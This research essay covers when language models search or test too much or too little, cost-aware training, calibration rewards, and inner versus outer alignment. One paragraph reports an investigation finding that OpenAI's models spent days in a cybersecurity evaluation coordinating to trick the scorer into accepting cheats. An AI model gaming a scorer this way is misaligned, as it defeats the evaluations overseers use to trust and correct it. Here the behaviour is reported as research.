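Language models often search for longer than is useful. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose until about seven searches and then declined. Over the whole range, tokens per correct answer grew from 722 to more than 9,000.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, looked for the reason. They gave seven models HotpotQA questions, at most eight actions each, and a search tool that they could make fail. When the tool failed, the models whose judgments they recorded called its results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right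 on 114.

The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions, so searches may have looked free. When the prompt did state the limit, the smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave most of their answers on the last permitted action, as the stopping rule prescribes when searches are free. Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty of 0.05 per search, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The smaller models still waited until the last action. A model with 32 billion parameters responded partly to its own judgments, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever the evidence.

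Models can also search too little. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, that it could answer from its own knowledge, it answered before seeing any genuine result 55 percent of the time on questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures.

The price in these experiments appeared only in the prompt, and nobody had trained the models on it. The results therefore concern how well models follow instructions about costs, not what models would learn if their reward included the price.

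Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, did penalize gathering information during training. Their model, Qwen3-8B again, had to write code to read a data file in an unknown format. It could run a test that revealed one feature of the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. Each test and each run multiplied the final reward by a factor, usually below 1, that varied from task to task. When a run reduces the reward much less than a test does, it can be best to guess the format from the file's name and run the code at once.

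| Model | Tests per task | Accuracy | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.67 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Trained on the priced reward | 2.13 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained on it with estimates of the likely format | 1.98 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Training with a reward that penalized tests and code runs worked on average, since the model ran fewer tests and gave more correct answers. But it habitually tested before running any code, even when the penalty for a run was small. The model adapted to the penalties only when a small separate program estimated the file's likely format from its name and supplied the probabilities in the prompt. The training data contained the same link between names and formats for the models with and without these estimates.

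Ding and colleagues conclude that the model could weigh costs against benefits but didn't know the probabilities. In a simple game with a prize in one of three boxes, the untrained model followed the best policy 94 percent of the time when the prompt gave the probabilities and 23 percent when it didn't. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) also suggests that benefits are harder to judge than prices. It compared rules for deciding when to search at a given price per token. A rule that used an estimate of the gain for each question beat the best fixed choice by 2.48 points. Adding estimates of each search's cost improved the result by only 0.01 points, and using the cost estimates alone brought no clear improvement.

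A system that works for a reward may also gain by learning how the scorer works instead of about its task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The inquiry found that OpenAI's models spent days during a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation on coordinated efforts to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

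### Can a correctly stated objective teach the wrong thing?

Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, tries to state human objectives correctly. Autor and colleagues argue that even a correctly stated objective can create hidden incentives that harm what a machine learns.

Autor and colleagues describe the problem with the terms inner and outer alignment, by analogy with a 2019 paper by Hubinger and coauthors. In that paper, outer alignment is whether the training objective matches what people want, and inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective or some other goal it acquired in training. Autor and colleagues use "outer" for the problem of learning informative probabilities, and "inner" for the problem of turning those probabilities into predictions that reflect human costs. Both problems are about the incentives in a loss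 function. Autor and colleagues don't claim that a classifier has goals of its own, so their results aren't evidence about whether a language model might acquire unintended goals.

The results on X-rays and photographs support the wider claim for classifiers, although a weaker incentive to learn is only one possible cause of these results. Autor and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out sequential and interactive settings, which include those where a model decides whether to search again.

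The findings about guessing illustrate a different problem, in which the designer states the objective wrongly, so they don't add support for Autor and colleagues' claim. A reward of 1 for correct answers doesn't express the objective of a user who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and Damani and colleagues improved calibration by changing that reward. To support Autor and colleagues' claim, a researcher would have to train a language model on a reward that does express the user's objective and find that it scores worse on that reward than a model trained on something else and adjusted afterward.

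We can make this comparison roughly using Damani and colleagues' results. Their confidence reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. We can calculate it for the model trained on that reward and for the model trained on correctness, whose confidence comes from a separate classifier. They repeated the experiment with training on mathematics problems, which provides two more comparisons. The last column uses the better of two classifiers.

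| Training questions | Test questions | Confidence in the reward | Confidence added afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA | Six other collections | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | Five other collections | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Neither method is consistently better. Adding confidence afterward did slightly better for the models trained on mathematics, but another training run might reverse that difference. Including confidence in the reward did clearly better when a model trained on HotpotQA faced other kinds of questions. The comparison is also looser than the one for classifiers, because the added confidence comes from a second trained model rather than a formula.

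A penalty for each search could in principle have the effect that Autor and colleagues describe. Suppose that early in training a model uses search results so poorly that a search raises its expected score by only 0.02, but that with practice the gain would grow to 0.20. If the reward includes the correct penalty of 0.05 from the start, training will discourage searching before the model has learned to benefit from it. A designer might do better to add the penalty only later in training. This is conjecture, and Ding and colleagues' model shows no sign of the effect, since it kept testing when it could have avoided the penalty.

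A researcher could test the idea by training one model with a penalty for each search from the start and another without it, then adding a stopping rule to the second and comparing their scores after subtracting the penalties. Zhang and colleagues have tried such a rule on models that were already trained. Once a model had judged five results in a row useless, their program let it do nothing but answer. This raised every model's success rate when the search tool had failed, and Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across all conditions rose from 50 to 60 percent.
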